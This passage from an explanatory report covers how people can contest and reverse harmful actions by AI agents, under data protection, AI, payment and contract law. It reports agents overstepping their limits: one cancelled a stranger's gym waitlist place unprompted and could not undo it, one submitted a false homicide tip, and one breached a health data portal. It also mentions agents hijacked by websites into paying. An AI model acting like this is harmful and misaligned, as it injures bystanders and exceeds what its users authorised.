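These duties fall on the controller, the organisation or person that decides why and how to process personal data. An agent can complicate this definition because, as Reed and colleagues note, the user sets the goal but the agent works out the means. The AEPD holds that a company remains responsible for processing that it hands to an agent. On that view, the energy company is responsible because it chose to use an agent, even if it arguably never chose to search only under the current reference number.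 A firm that supplies the agent as a service is normally a processor, which handles the data on the company's behalf.

The Dutch authority took the same position in February 2026, as Nannini and colleagues report. The UK's ICO had already published a similar analysis of agents, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

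It is much less clear who is responsible when a consumer's own agent does the harm, as with the agent that removed another member from a booking system's waitlist. Three parties could be the controller:

- **The agent's user.** The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, which probably includes booking a class. The exemption is narrow, however. In the Ryneš case in 2014, the EU's top court refused to apply it to a home security camera that also filmed the street, and removing a stranger from a company's waitlist also reaches beyond the home.
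- **The agent's supplier.** It may be a controller if it decides how the agent uses personal data, but it will reply that it was only following the user's instructions.
- **The booking company.** It is the controller of the waitlist. It will reply that an authorised user made a valid request and that it decided nothing about the member who lost their place.

Reed and colleagues call a person in that member's position the "recipient", someone who experiences the AI's action but has no part in producing it. They argue that no single party in the supply chain has all the information, so it makes little sense to put every duty on one of them. Dividing the duties may be fair to companies, but it leaves the recipient to work out which company to approach. In practice the booking company is the best choice, whatever its legal position, because it can look up the change and restore the person's place.

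### A challenge does not stop the clock

If the energy customer shows that the closure was a solely automated decision, Article 22 gives them the right to contest it. The article doesn't require the company to suspend the closure while it considers the challenge, or to have kept a means of reversing it.

The time limits make this a practical problem. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company has one month to respond to such a request and can take two more if the request is complex. If the customer objects on day 10, the company can lawfully answer as late as about day 40, or about day 100 with the extension, but its backup expires on day 30.

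Regulators and courts take much longer. The privacy group noyb complained about KSV1870 and Unsere Wasserkraft in August 2024, and the Austrian authority ruled almost 13 months later. OQ complained to the regulator about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the CJEU gave its judgment in December 2023. According to SCHUFA, it had erased the score by then. Such rulings can change how an industry works, but they come too late to restore an account.

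Article 18 helps more with timing. It lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data require the company to restrict its use while it checks. If the customer does this before the default report goes out, the company generally has to stop using the record of missed payments, so it can't send the report. Article 18 also lets people ask a company to keep data that it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. A customer who asked for this on day 10 could stop the company from deleting the backup. But the right doesn't reopen the account, and few people would think to ask for the backup to be kept, since they would have to know that both the right and the backup exist.

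Legislators could instead build the delay into the process. German law on credit scoring does something similar by letting agencies count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions. One way to meet them is for the creditor to send two written reminders, the first at least four weeks before the debt is counted, and to warn the debtor that an agency may count it. This route is open only if the debtor has not disputed the debt. Under it, the energy customer would have had at least four weeks to produce bank statements, and disputing the debt would have kept it out of the score.

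The German rule has other routes. One of them, for contracts that the creditor can end without notice because of arrears, requires a warning but no four-week wait. The court that referred SCHUFA also doubted whether the rule was compatible with the GDPR. Even so, the rule shows that legislation can delay a harmful effect until the affected person has had time to respond, much as a staged commit does in software.

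### Data protection by design

Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, may already close some of the gap. The GDPR obliges companies to correct inaccurate data without delay, and a company whose agent overwrites records without keeping the old values may be unable to do so. Article 22 also requires "suitable measures" to protect people, including at least the right to contest a decision. A hearing that can't change anything is hardly a suitable measure, so on this reading a company that lets an agent close accounts must also be able to reopen them.

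The AEPD partly supports this view. Besides reversal, it recommends human approval before irreversible actions, and its examples include permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments. It also suggests keeping a record of the inputs and settings behind a decision so that someone can rerun the decision. The energy company could then test whether the agent would still close the account once it had the three missing payments.

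There are good reasons to doubt that Article 25 requires all this:

- **The duty is flexible.** Companies may take account of cost, risk and the state of the art. The AEPD itself only asks them to "assess the need" for measures to reverse an agent's actions, and its guidance doesn't bind courts.
- **It applies to controllers.** The GDPR merely encourages the makers of software to design for data protection, so a company may find that no agent on the market has the features it needs.
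- **It depends on foresight.** Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes companies can predict the risks they create, which is difficult when an agent chooses its own methods.
- **It conflicts with deletion.** Snapshots keep extra copies of personal data, while the GDPR tells companies not to keep data longer than necessary. If a customer asks the company to erase an account, an agent that quietly keeps a copy for later recovery may break the law.

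The last conflict is manageable. The company could save only the fields the agent changed, keep them for as long as a customer can reasonably be expected to complain, and then delete them. This would cost very little for an account status. The design argument is convincing for changes inside a company's own systems but weak for anything beyond them, such as a lender's refusal.

### The AI Act, California and the UK

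Newer laws approach the problem differently. Here they are set beside Article 22, with their likely effect on the overnight closure:

| Rule | What it gives | Does it cover the closure? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban with exceptions; human intervention and a right to contest | Yes | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Probably not | Originally August 2026; Parliament and the Council backed December 2027 |
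| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of certain decisions | Probably not | Originally August 2026 |
| California's automated decision rules | Notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal | No | From January 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information, human intervention and a right to contest | Yes | Since February 2026 |

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are defined mainly by their use. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing someone's creditworthiness but not ordinary billing. Those duties probably wouldn't apply to the energy agent unless the company also used it to predict which customers will pay.

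For systems it does cover, Article 14 comes closer than Article 22 to requiring reversal. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. Nannini and colleagues argue that where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards isn't enough, and companies also need confirmation prompts, undo features where technically feasible, and limits on what the agent does alone. They also propose pausing only the steps that depend on a disputed action, so that the others can continue. In the energy case, all four steps depend on the same reading of the payment record, so all four would wait. But Article 14 gives these powers to the company's overseers, and the customer can't use them.

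Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people only a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so people would keep this right even if a clerk carefully reviewed the decision. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling may influence how courts interpret Article 86.

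A Sofia court asked the CJEU whether Article 86 entitles a phone customer to know how a company's automated invoices were produced, according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). The CJEU rejected a second request from the same court as inadmissible because it lacked information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). Phone billing isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 86 seems a poor basis for such claims. Still, the court's questions show that people want explanations of automated bills as well as credit refusals.

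Nannini and colleagues report that in March 2026 Parliament and the Council both backed delaying the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties affected by the delay. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the delayed chapter, so it may have little practical effect before the new dates.

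California's rules, made under the state's consumer privacy law, cover significant decisions about financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They would cover a lender's refusal based on the default report, but not the closing of an energy account. Businesses that already use automated systems for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the system beforehand and generally let them opt out, unless they let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Unlike a right to contest, an opt-out protects people before any harm occurs, but it requires them to foresee a mistake they have no particular reason to expect.

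California also defines human involvement more precisely than the GDPR. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves 300 closures without analysing them would not meet this definition either.

In Britain, where the energy company actually operates, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. For most personal data, companies no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to let software make a significant decision. They still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and the stricter limits still apply to health data and other sensitive information. The overnight closure could therefore be lawful in Britain even if it would be unlawful in the EU.

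In return, the company must tell the customer about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the clerk's six seconds would matter in Britain too. The Act doesn't suspend the decision during a challenge, but it allows ministers to require further safeguards by regulation. They could use that power to make a company keep its backup and hold back any default report until it has answered the customer.

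## Giving affected people a workable way to challenge an action

The energy customer may have a right to contest the closure but be unable to use it, for instance because the company's phone menu requires an active account number. Contestability researchers study what people need in order to use such a right. They mostly write about decisions such as refusing a loan, so their proposals must be adapted somewhat for agents, which can affect people who have never heard of them.

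### From appeals to contestability by design

In 2019 Marco Almada proposed "contestability by design". As Lyons and colleagues describe it, a company should involve a representative group of the people affected while building the system, so that it finds risks early and makes fewer decisions that people need to contest. It should also give people information about each decision and a way to object, perhaps through the same website or app. If the energy company had asked a few customers what could go wrong with automatic closures, one of them might well have mentioned payments sent under an old reference number.

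Lyons and colleagues studied views on what an appeal should involve, using submissions to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on AI ethics principles. One of the principles was contestability, and 65 of the 116 published submissions discussed it or related ideas such as redress. Most came from academics and businesses, so they are weak evidence of what people harmed by a decision want. Together, they describe a process in which the person learns of the decision and how to contest it, receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new decision. Many submitters added that a review is of little use without redress, such as compensation or a reversal of the effects.

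The submissions disagreed about who should review decisions. The organisation that made the decision can usually reverse it fastest, while an ombudsman or court is more independent. Several submissions wanted a human reviewer, and one wanted this even where a person had made the original decision with an AI system's help. National Australia Bank objected that a person who remakes a decision may introduce bias and reach a result that nobody can reproduce. Some submissions wanted to let lawyers or other groups complain on people's behalf or bring class actions.

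Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, go further than appeals. They use their own earlier framework, which calls an AI system contestable if it stays open to human intervention throughout its life and gives the people it affects a continuing "procedural relationship" with those who control it. The framework has five system features and six development practices. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, mention several of the practices, including safeguards before launch, feedback from users and oversight by third parties. Alfrink and colleagues concede that the framework is mostly theoretical and that nobody has validated it. They showed 17 Amsterdam civil servants a video of an imaginary camera car based on the framework and interviewed them. The interviews revealed practical obstacles, such as the city's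 need for more capacity to run such systems responsibly and the risk that residents who took part in designing them might not represent the rest.

Amsterdam's parking enforcement already does much of what the submissions proposed. A camera car photographs number plates, and a driver who hasn't paid has five minutes to do so. An inspector then looks at four photographs for signs of an exception, such as someone unloading, and can send a colleague to check if in doubt. Anyone who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs, and a separate service will object on their behalf for free. A similar website that showed the payment record would help the energy customer. But parking is an easy case, because a few photographs contain most of the evidence and the city doesn't report the fine to lenders.

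### Why an explanation is not enough

Suppose the energy company does explain its decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the standard techniques for explaining AI decisions don't give people sufficient grounds to overturn one. Applied to the energy account, their argument starts from a fact the company can't observe directly, *y*, which is 1 if the customer really failed to pay and 0 if not. By the company's own standards, the correct decision is to close the account only when *y* = 1. Since it has to infer *y* from its records, the best it can do is:

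*d*(*x*) = 1 (close) if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, otherwise 0

Here *x* is the accurate information about the customer, *p*(*x*) is the true probability of arrears given that information, and *τ* is how sure the company wants to be. What the company actually does is:

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 (close) if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, otherwise 0

*x̃* is the information it holds, and *p̂* is its system's estimate. A wrongful closure can come from bad data (*x̃* differs from *x*), a bad estimate (*p̂* differs from *p*), or bad luck, because even a well-founded estimate is sometimes wrong about an individual.

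Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four things that a person might be able to show, listed here from strongest to weakest with examples from the energy account:

| What the customer can show | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about the facts | Bank statements prove all three payments |
| Accurate information doesn't support the decision | The agent's data left out payments under the old reference number |
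| The system decides some similar case wrongly | A bill one penny smaller would have saved the account |
| The system's estimates are off for some similar case | An extra payment would have raised the estimated chance of arrears |

Explanations apply only to the bottom two rows. In an example from the paper, a loan applicant learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved the chance of approval. That seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong somewhere, but the bank can reply that it would have refused this applicant anyway.

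To reach the top two rows, a person needs other evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues list three kinds: incorrect information about the person, overlooked facts that settle the matter, and disagreement between equally well-supported models. For an agent, a rough equivalent of the third would be disagreement between repeated runs on the same payment record. If the agent closes the account in only six of ten runs, the company can hardly claim that the record required closing it.

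For the energy customer, the bank statements are the best evidence by far, because they prove the payments were made. The customer still needs the explanation to know which payments the company thinks are missing. The framework is less useful to someone who did miss three payments and thinks it harsh to lose an account without a phone call, because it lets people challenge a company for breaking its own principles but not for the principles themselves.

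*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out that explaining how a system reached a decision doesn't directly show whether the system obeyed the rules. The paper proposes that a company translate its legal duties into rules that a program can check, ideally with the regulator's approval, and run the check when someone contests a decision.

Their example is Lufthansa, whose fares rose by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa first said that its pricing algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority dismissed this defence but cleared the airline because the cheaper seats had sold out and prices in each band were comparable with earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn these points into checkable rules, such as that cheaper bands must sell out before more expensive ones open and that a band's price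 must stay within 30% of its five-year average. The energy company could similarly require its agent to search for payments under every reference number a customer has ever had. The agent's log would then show at once that it had broken this rule.

### Three cases of people outside the interaction

People who don't know that an agent has acted have the least chance to object. One example is the gym member, mentioned earlier, who was removed from a waitlist. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, an Australian man asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude on the OpenClaw harness to book him into a popular class. He was fourth on the waitlist, and when he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, it replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place as a test.

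The user told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The gym's booking software checked whether a user was allowed to book a class or join a waitlist for someone else, but it didn't check permission for cancellations. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the waitlist but not put them back. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the end, and nobody appears to have told them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the event to 30 April 2026. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported it on 10 August.

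In the second case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it probably did little harm. But the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). If the tip had named an innocent person and reached a detective, that person would have had no reason to suspect that an AI system was involved.

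In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI's disclosure did not reach the Australian government until September. Until then, patients couldn't complain about any access to their records, because even the government didn't know about the breach.

In all three cases, the news came too late for the energy company's 30-day backup, had the harm been a wrongful closure.

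### Notice, and someone to answer for the agent

The energy customer at least got an email. A useful notice would also say that software made the decision, list the three payments it counted as missing, and give an address that accepts replies. The company should send it before reporting the default, while a reply can still prevent the harm.

Giving notice is harder when the agent belongs to somebody else, because the agent's user may not know whom it has affected and may prefer to keep quiet. Wang and colleagues point out that disclosure and repair normally happen through an agent's interface, which the people harmed often don't have. The service that the agent acts on can often reach them. The gym's booking software, for example, held the member's account details and could have sent an automatic message saying that someone had cancelled their place.

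The affected person then needs to find whoever is responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, proposes shared systems outside the agents, including identifiers for individual agents, ways to tie an agent to a person or company that is responsible for it, and ways to void or undo its actions. With an identifier, the gym could have recorded which agent cancelled the place and passed the member's complaint to its operator without revealing the user's name. If cancellations could be undone for, say, an hour, the agent could have reversed this one as soon as its user objected.

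Identifiers work only if agents present them. An agent that fills in a public web form, as in Philadelphia, looks like any other visitor unless its operator labels it or the site requires proof of identity. Someone who runs an open-source harness at home can remove the label. Identifiers should therefore work best between established companies. The energy company could start by putting its name and a case number on everything its agent sends.

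### A record of the instruction, the evidence and the effect

The waitlist case shows why the record has to include the user's instruction. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the user had brought the problem on himself by asking to be moved to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. But the ABC reported that the agent cancelled the booking before he asked. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the ASD (2026), described the removal as an unintended way of achieving what the user had requested, and one he hadn't explicitly approved. A log with the time of each message and tool call would settle whether he asked before the agent cancelled the booking. The log would also matter for compensation, because liability in Australia depends partly on what the user authorised, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

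Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend keeping, as evidence, the inputs the system received, the state of the world at the time, and the version of the system that made the decision. In the energy case, the agent's failed search would not reveal the mistake, so the company would also need a record of the three payments filed under the old reference number.

The record should also include the action's effects, with the old and new values and everyone who received them. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two main public databases of AI incidents records whether an outcome could be undone or whom it affected. A company with the same gaps in its own logs can't tell a complainant what it can put right.

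### A reviewer who can reverse the action

A sympathetic reviewer who lacks the right permissions can't correct a mistake, just as the gym agent got an error message when it was told to fix its own. The energy company's reviewer must be able to change the account status, issue a refund, and tell the credit agency to correct the entry. If three different departments handle these tasks, one person has to be responsible for getting all three done.

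The reviewer should also be someone who didn't make the original decision. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite psychological research in which people saw an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker heard it. The same research links slow and costly procedures with lower perceived fairness. These findings concern perceived fairness, not accuracy, but a new reviewer is probably also less inclined to defend the closure. The energy company therefore shouldn't ask the same agent to check its own work against the same payment record.

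The customer must also be able to respond. Alfrink and colleagues cite Sarra's argument that a human in the loop is insufficient without a real exchange between that person and the one affected. A reviewer who rereads the company's record will find three missing payments every time, and only the customer can point out the old reference number.

### Suspending the effects during a review

A review that takes weeks protects the customer only if the harm stops in the meantime. The company could reopen the account provisionally, hold the fee, ask the credit agency to suppress the default, and keep the backup past day 30.

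Whether to suspend an effect depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *q* be the chance that the complaint is justified, *H* the harm to a wronged customer if the effect continues during the review, and *K* the company's loss from a needless suspension. Suspension is worthwhile when:

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *K*

As an invented example, suppose only one complaint in five is justified, leaving a default on file during the review costs a wronged customer £500 on average, and suppressing a correct default costs £10. The left side is £100 and the right side is £8, so the company should suppress the default even though most complaints are wrong. Continuing to supply energy to someone who never pays costs more, so the company might reasonably limit that to one short review. *K* should also include lenders' interest in seeing correct defaults, which makes a quick review more important.

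For the waitlist, suspending the action would have meant holding the disputed place until the gym had spoken to both people. The gym has to do this before the class starts, so it has only hours or days, while a data protection complaint can take months.

### Passing the correction on

Once the customer wins the challenge, the correction has to reach everyone who received the error. The GDPR already requires much of this for personal data, but a company can pass on the correction only if it knows who received the error. The energy company would need a list that includes the credit agency and the metering contractor, and the agency would need its own list of lenders that had looked at the customer's file since the default appeared.

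The correction also has to last. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as having committed crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claims, but they reappeared after three days. Likewise, an uncorrected note in the energy agent's memory could lead it to close the reopened account a month later, so the reviewer should correct the note too.

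Leofante and colleagues would also have the system change the rule behind a faulty decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant took a career break for training. A successful challenge leads the bank to allow exceptions for such breaks, which helps later applicants too. The energy company should likewise make its agent search old reference numbers, then look for other customers wrongly cut off. Otherwise each of them would have to discover and prove the same mistake alone.

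### Who appeals, and how often it works

Most of the available evidence comes from social media, where platforms remove posts and suspend accounts on a huge scale. Lyons and colleagues (2021) cite Myers West's survey of 519 users about content moderation. Of these, 230 (44%) had appealed, and many reported difficulties. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users never got a reply. Some platforms offered no review at all, so the 289 who didn't appeal can't all have been content with the decision.

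Public decisions have similar problems. Lyons and colleagues report findings by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that American state governments had failed to tell people about automated decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal. People can go to court, but that takes money, time and some knowledge of their rights, and those most affected by automated decisions often have the least of these.

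The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to publish how many complaints they receive about moderation decisions and how often they reverse themselves. Such figures are useful, but a high reversal rate can mean either that the appeal system works well or that the original decisions were poor. They also cover only people who complained. Suppose the energy agent closes 300 accounts, 30 of them wrongly. Twelve of the wronged customers complain, as do eight whose closures were correct, and the company reverses 11 of the wrongful closures. These figures are again invented:

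| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate among complaints | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Share of wrongful closures put right | 11 of 30 | 37% |

A company that publishes only the first figure will look more responsive than it is. To estimate the second, it would have to check a random sample of the closures that nobody contested. One of the Australian submissions, from a forum run by the accounting firm KPMG, similarly argued that the burden shouldn't fall only on victims and that organisations should look for harm themselves.

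Wang and colleagues coded 42 of 695 reported agent incidents (6%) as having no effective repair, and 20 of the 42 involved highly autonomous systems. Some of the other 94% may also have gone unrepaired, because the coders applied the label only where the sources supported it, and public reports often leave out what happened afterwards. Public databases are also unlikely to include incidents whose victims never learned of them.

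### Cost, frivolous complaints, privacy and finality

Reviews cost money, and Adobe warned in its submission to the Australian consultation that internal reviews could burden small businesses. Still, reviewing complaints takes less staff time than checking every action beforehand. A clerk who spends five minutes on each of 300 closures before they happen needs 25 hours, while reviewing 20 complaints at half an hour each takes 10 hours. Aler Tubella and colleagues similarly point out that running automatic checks on every decision would slow a system down. But the time saved depends partly on wronged customers not complaining, so the company shouldn't treat a low number of complaints as proof that it can skip the earlier check.

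Software could also handle the first exchange by asking the customer for a bank statement and matching it against the ledger. Leofante and colleagues want systems that can weigh a person's grounds for a challenge and revise their own decisions in this way. That should work for a clear factual error like the missing payments, provided that a person reviews any refusal. Lyons and colleagues (2020) caution that people may find a process without human contact less fair.

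Some customers who owe money will complain to gain time. The company can limit this by suspending the default report but not the debt, and by allowing only one suspension per closure unless the customer produces new evidence. Similarly, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. Automated complaints are a newer problem, since an agent that can fill in a police tip form can also file a thousand appeals. The energy company can largely solve this by tying each complaint to a customer account, but it must still accept complaints from people whose accounts the agent has closed. This solution doesn't work for a public form, which has no list of customers to check against.

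Detailed logs may contain the user's private messages and other people's data, and Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that thorough record-keeping can conflict with data protection. The affected person often needs only a small part of the log. The gym member needed to know that an agent had cancelled their place and when, but didn't need to read its user's WhatsApp conversation. A reviewer could see the full record and give each side a relevant extract, much as Amsterdam makes bystanders unrecognisable in its parking photographs. Where a company can't keep the full record, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest running the decision again under supervision, which can still reveal some breaches. This is less reliable for an agent, because it may act differently the second time.

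Reversing an action is hardest to justify when other people have relied on the outcome. Suppose the gym member discovers the cancellation a week later, after the next person on the waitlist has got a place in the class and arranged childcare for it. Giving the first member that place would move the loss to someone equally innocent. If the gym can't add an extra place, it would do better to leave the second person's booking alone and offer the first member priority for the next class. A deadline for complaints also protects people who need to know whether an outcome is final, but it should run from the day the affected person receives notice. If it ran from the day the agent acted, the gym member could lose the right to complain before learning of the cancellation.

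## Reversal rights in payments, purchases and contracts

The energy customer can try to get the £40 fee back without the company's help. The bank that issued the card can dispute the payment and take the money back, and the company then has to produce evidence to keep the fee. The customer has no such procedure for the closed account, the email or the default report. Consumer and contract law provide other ways out of a purchase, but their drafters mostly had human error and fraud in mind, so they suit some agent purchases better than others.

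### How a chargeback works

A card payment involves two banks, the cardholder's (the issuer) and the merchant's (the acquirer). A network such as Visa or Mastercard writes the rules that bind both. A dispute usually runs like this:

1. The cardholder tells the issuer what went wrong. The networks' time limit is typically 120 days.
2. The issuer decides whether to credit the cardholder and which type of dispute applies, such as fraud or goods that never arrived.
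3. The acquirer takes the money from the merchant under their contract.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a delivery record.
5. If the banks still disagree, the network decides, and the losing side also pays a fee.

The merchant therefore bears most losses, and often loses the goods too. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that merchants with too many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their card processing. In some fraud disputes, the card issuer bears the loss instead because the buyer passed an extra check, such as entering a code sent to a phone. According to the payment processor Worldpay, no such "liability shift" exists yet for purchases by agents.

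Much of this protection is voluntary. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a US banking trade group, explains that card networks give cardholders more than federal law requires and fund the extra protection through fees on merchants.

### Why some payments are harder to recall

A chargeback works because the merchant has a continuing contract with a bank that can take money back. An instant bank transfer reaches the recipient within seconds, and the recipient may move the money on just as fast. Payments on the US instant networks, RTP and FedNow, are final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient doesn't have to agree.

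The law can still make someone compensate the payer. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a transfer to a scammer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rules cover only fraud, so they wouldn't help a customer whose own agent paid the wrong person by mistake.

With most cryptocurrencies, no bank or operator can reverse a confirmed payment, and only the recipient can send the money back. Issuers of some stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them, but freezing doesn't refund the payer. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will choose these payment methods and so consumers will lose protection. The banks it represents earn card fees, so they have an interest in this argument, but the risk is real. If paying by stablecoin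 saves 2% but rules out refunds, the buyer loses money overall once more than about 2% of purchases need a full refund. Users should therefore be able to set which payment method an agent uses, as well as its budget.

### Whether an agent's overreach is unauthorised

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what consumers lose to unauthorised payments and make the bank prove that a disputed payment was authorised. The difficulty is what happens when consumers give somebody access and that person goes too far:

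| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's maximum loss from unauthorised payments | $50, $500 or unlimited, depending on how soon the consumer reports the problem | $50, and usually nothing for online orders made with only the card's details |
| Someone with permission to pay exceeds it | Consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop | Cardholder is liable until they tell the issuer to stop |
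| Consumer never accepted the goods | No right under Regulation E, though network rules may help | Consumer can dispute the charge |

The second row comes from official commentary by a regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* uses a family member and a co-worker as its examples of people who exceed their authority. Its *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* takes the same approach to credit cards.

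Both regulations define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. One could treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, in which case the consumer made the payment, or treat the company behind the agent as the person to whom the consumer gave access. The consumer probably pays either way. Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks largely settled for this reason, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" for credit cards. Goodwin is probably right about an agent that has permission to shop and buys the wrong thing, but the case is harder when the agent has no permission to buy anything.

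Under Regulation E, negligence can't increase a consumer's liability, so someone who writes a PIN on a debit card keeps the usual liability limits, according to the CFPB. But a consumer who gives the same card to an AI agent may have no limit, even if they instruct the agent carefully.

Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may still bear the risk, partly because Regulation E also requires them to correct an "incorrect" transfer. But if an agent orders $31 of groceries and the bank pays $31, the bank has made no error. Both regulations also protect consumers when someone obtains their card through fraud, but it is unclear whether that includes a website that hijacks an agent and tricks it into paying.

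Businesses have less protection. Under the state laws that govern commercial transfers, a company is generally bound by even an unauthorised payment if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

### Errors, withdrawal and automated contracts

A buyer can also challenge the contract instead of the payment. Nearly every US state, though not New York, has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It allows two "electronic agents", programs that act without human review, to form a binding contract even if no person knew of the terms.

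Section 10 of the UETA lets an individual cancel a transaction that resulted from their own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly on learning of it, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. For example, a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's ordering bot could cancel if the bot never showed the order for review.

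That rule covers an error made by a person but not one made by the person's own agent. The buyer could argue that the agent's error counts as their own, but most online shops show an order summary before payment, which would probably defeat the claim. Where section 10's specific rules don't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, and it rarely helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to notice anything wrong.

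Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to show that anyone was at fault. For goods, the period runs from delivery. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, while the consumer usually pays to send the goods back. Since 19 June 2026, a further directive has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, which an agent could in principle use to reverse its own purchase.

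The exceptions include many things people want agents to buy. Consumers can't withdraw from hotel bookings or event tickets for particular dates, and the right generally doesn't cover passenger transport such as flights. It also excludes custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and services that the seller has fully performed with the consumer's prior consent.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. By default, it attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A seller would therefore struggle to enforce a sale if an agent offered $10,000 for a $100 chair, but not if it placed an ordinary order. The model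 law has legal force only where a country enacts it.

### What a record of authorisation proves

A bank can usually see what an agent spent but not what the customer asked for, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, is meant to provide that missing information through digitally signed records called mandates. If the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the basket, and then the user signs them too. If the user will be away, they sign an instruction beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A separate payment mandate shows the network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

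The card networks are building their own schemes. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard's Agent Pay framework lets merchants accept agents' payments under their existing card agreements. American Express has promised to back purchases that registered agents make for cardholders. As of November 2026, it was the only credit card provider to cover incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers remain wary.

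A valid signature shows that somebody with the user's key approved particular words or limits, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the user read or understood them, or that the purchase made sense. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight within every limit the user set, but with one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller would miss the connecting flight, even though the record would prove that the agent obeyed its instructions.

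A signed record can therefore count against the user as well as for them. An instruction to buy eggs for no more than $10 would be good evidence against a $31 purchase, but an instruction to buy the cheapest eggs available, with no price limit, might justify it. Complying with a network's rules doesn't settle a dispute between the user and the agent's provider. In such a dispute, Goodwin expects courts to ask what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

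### The $31 eggs

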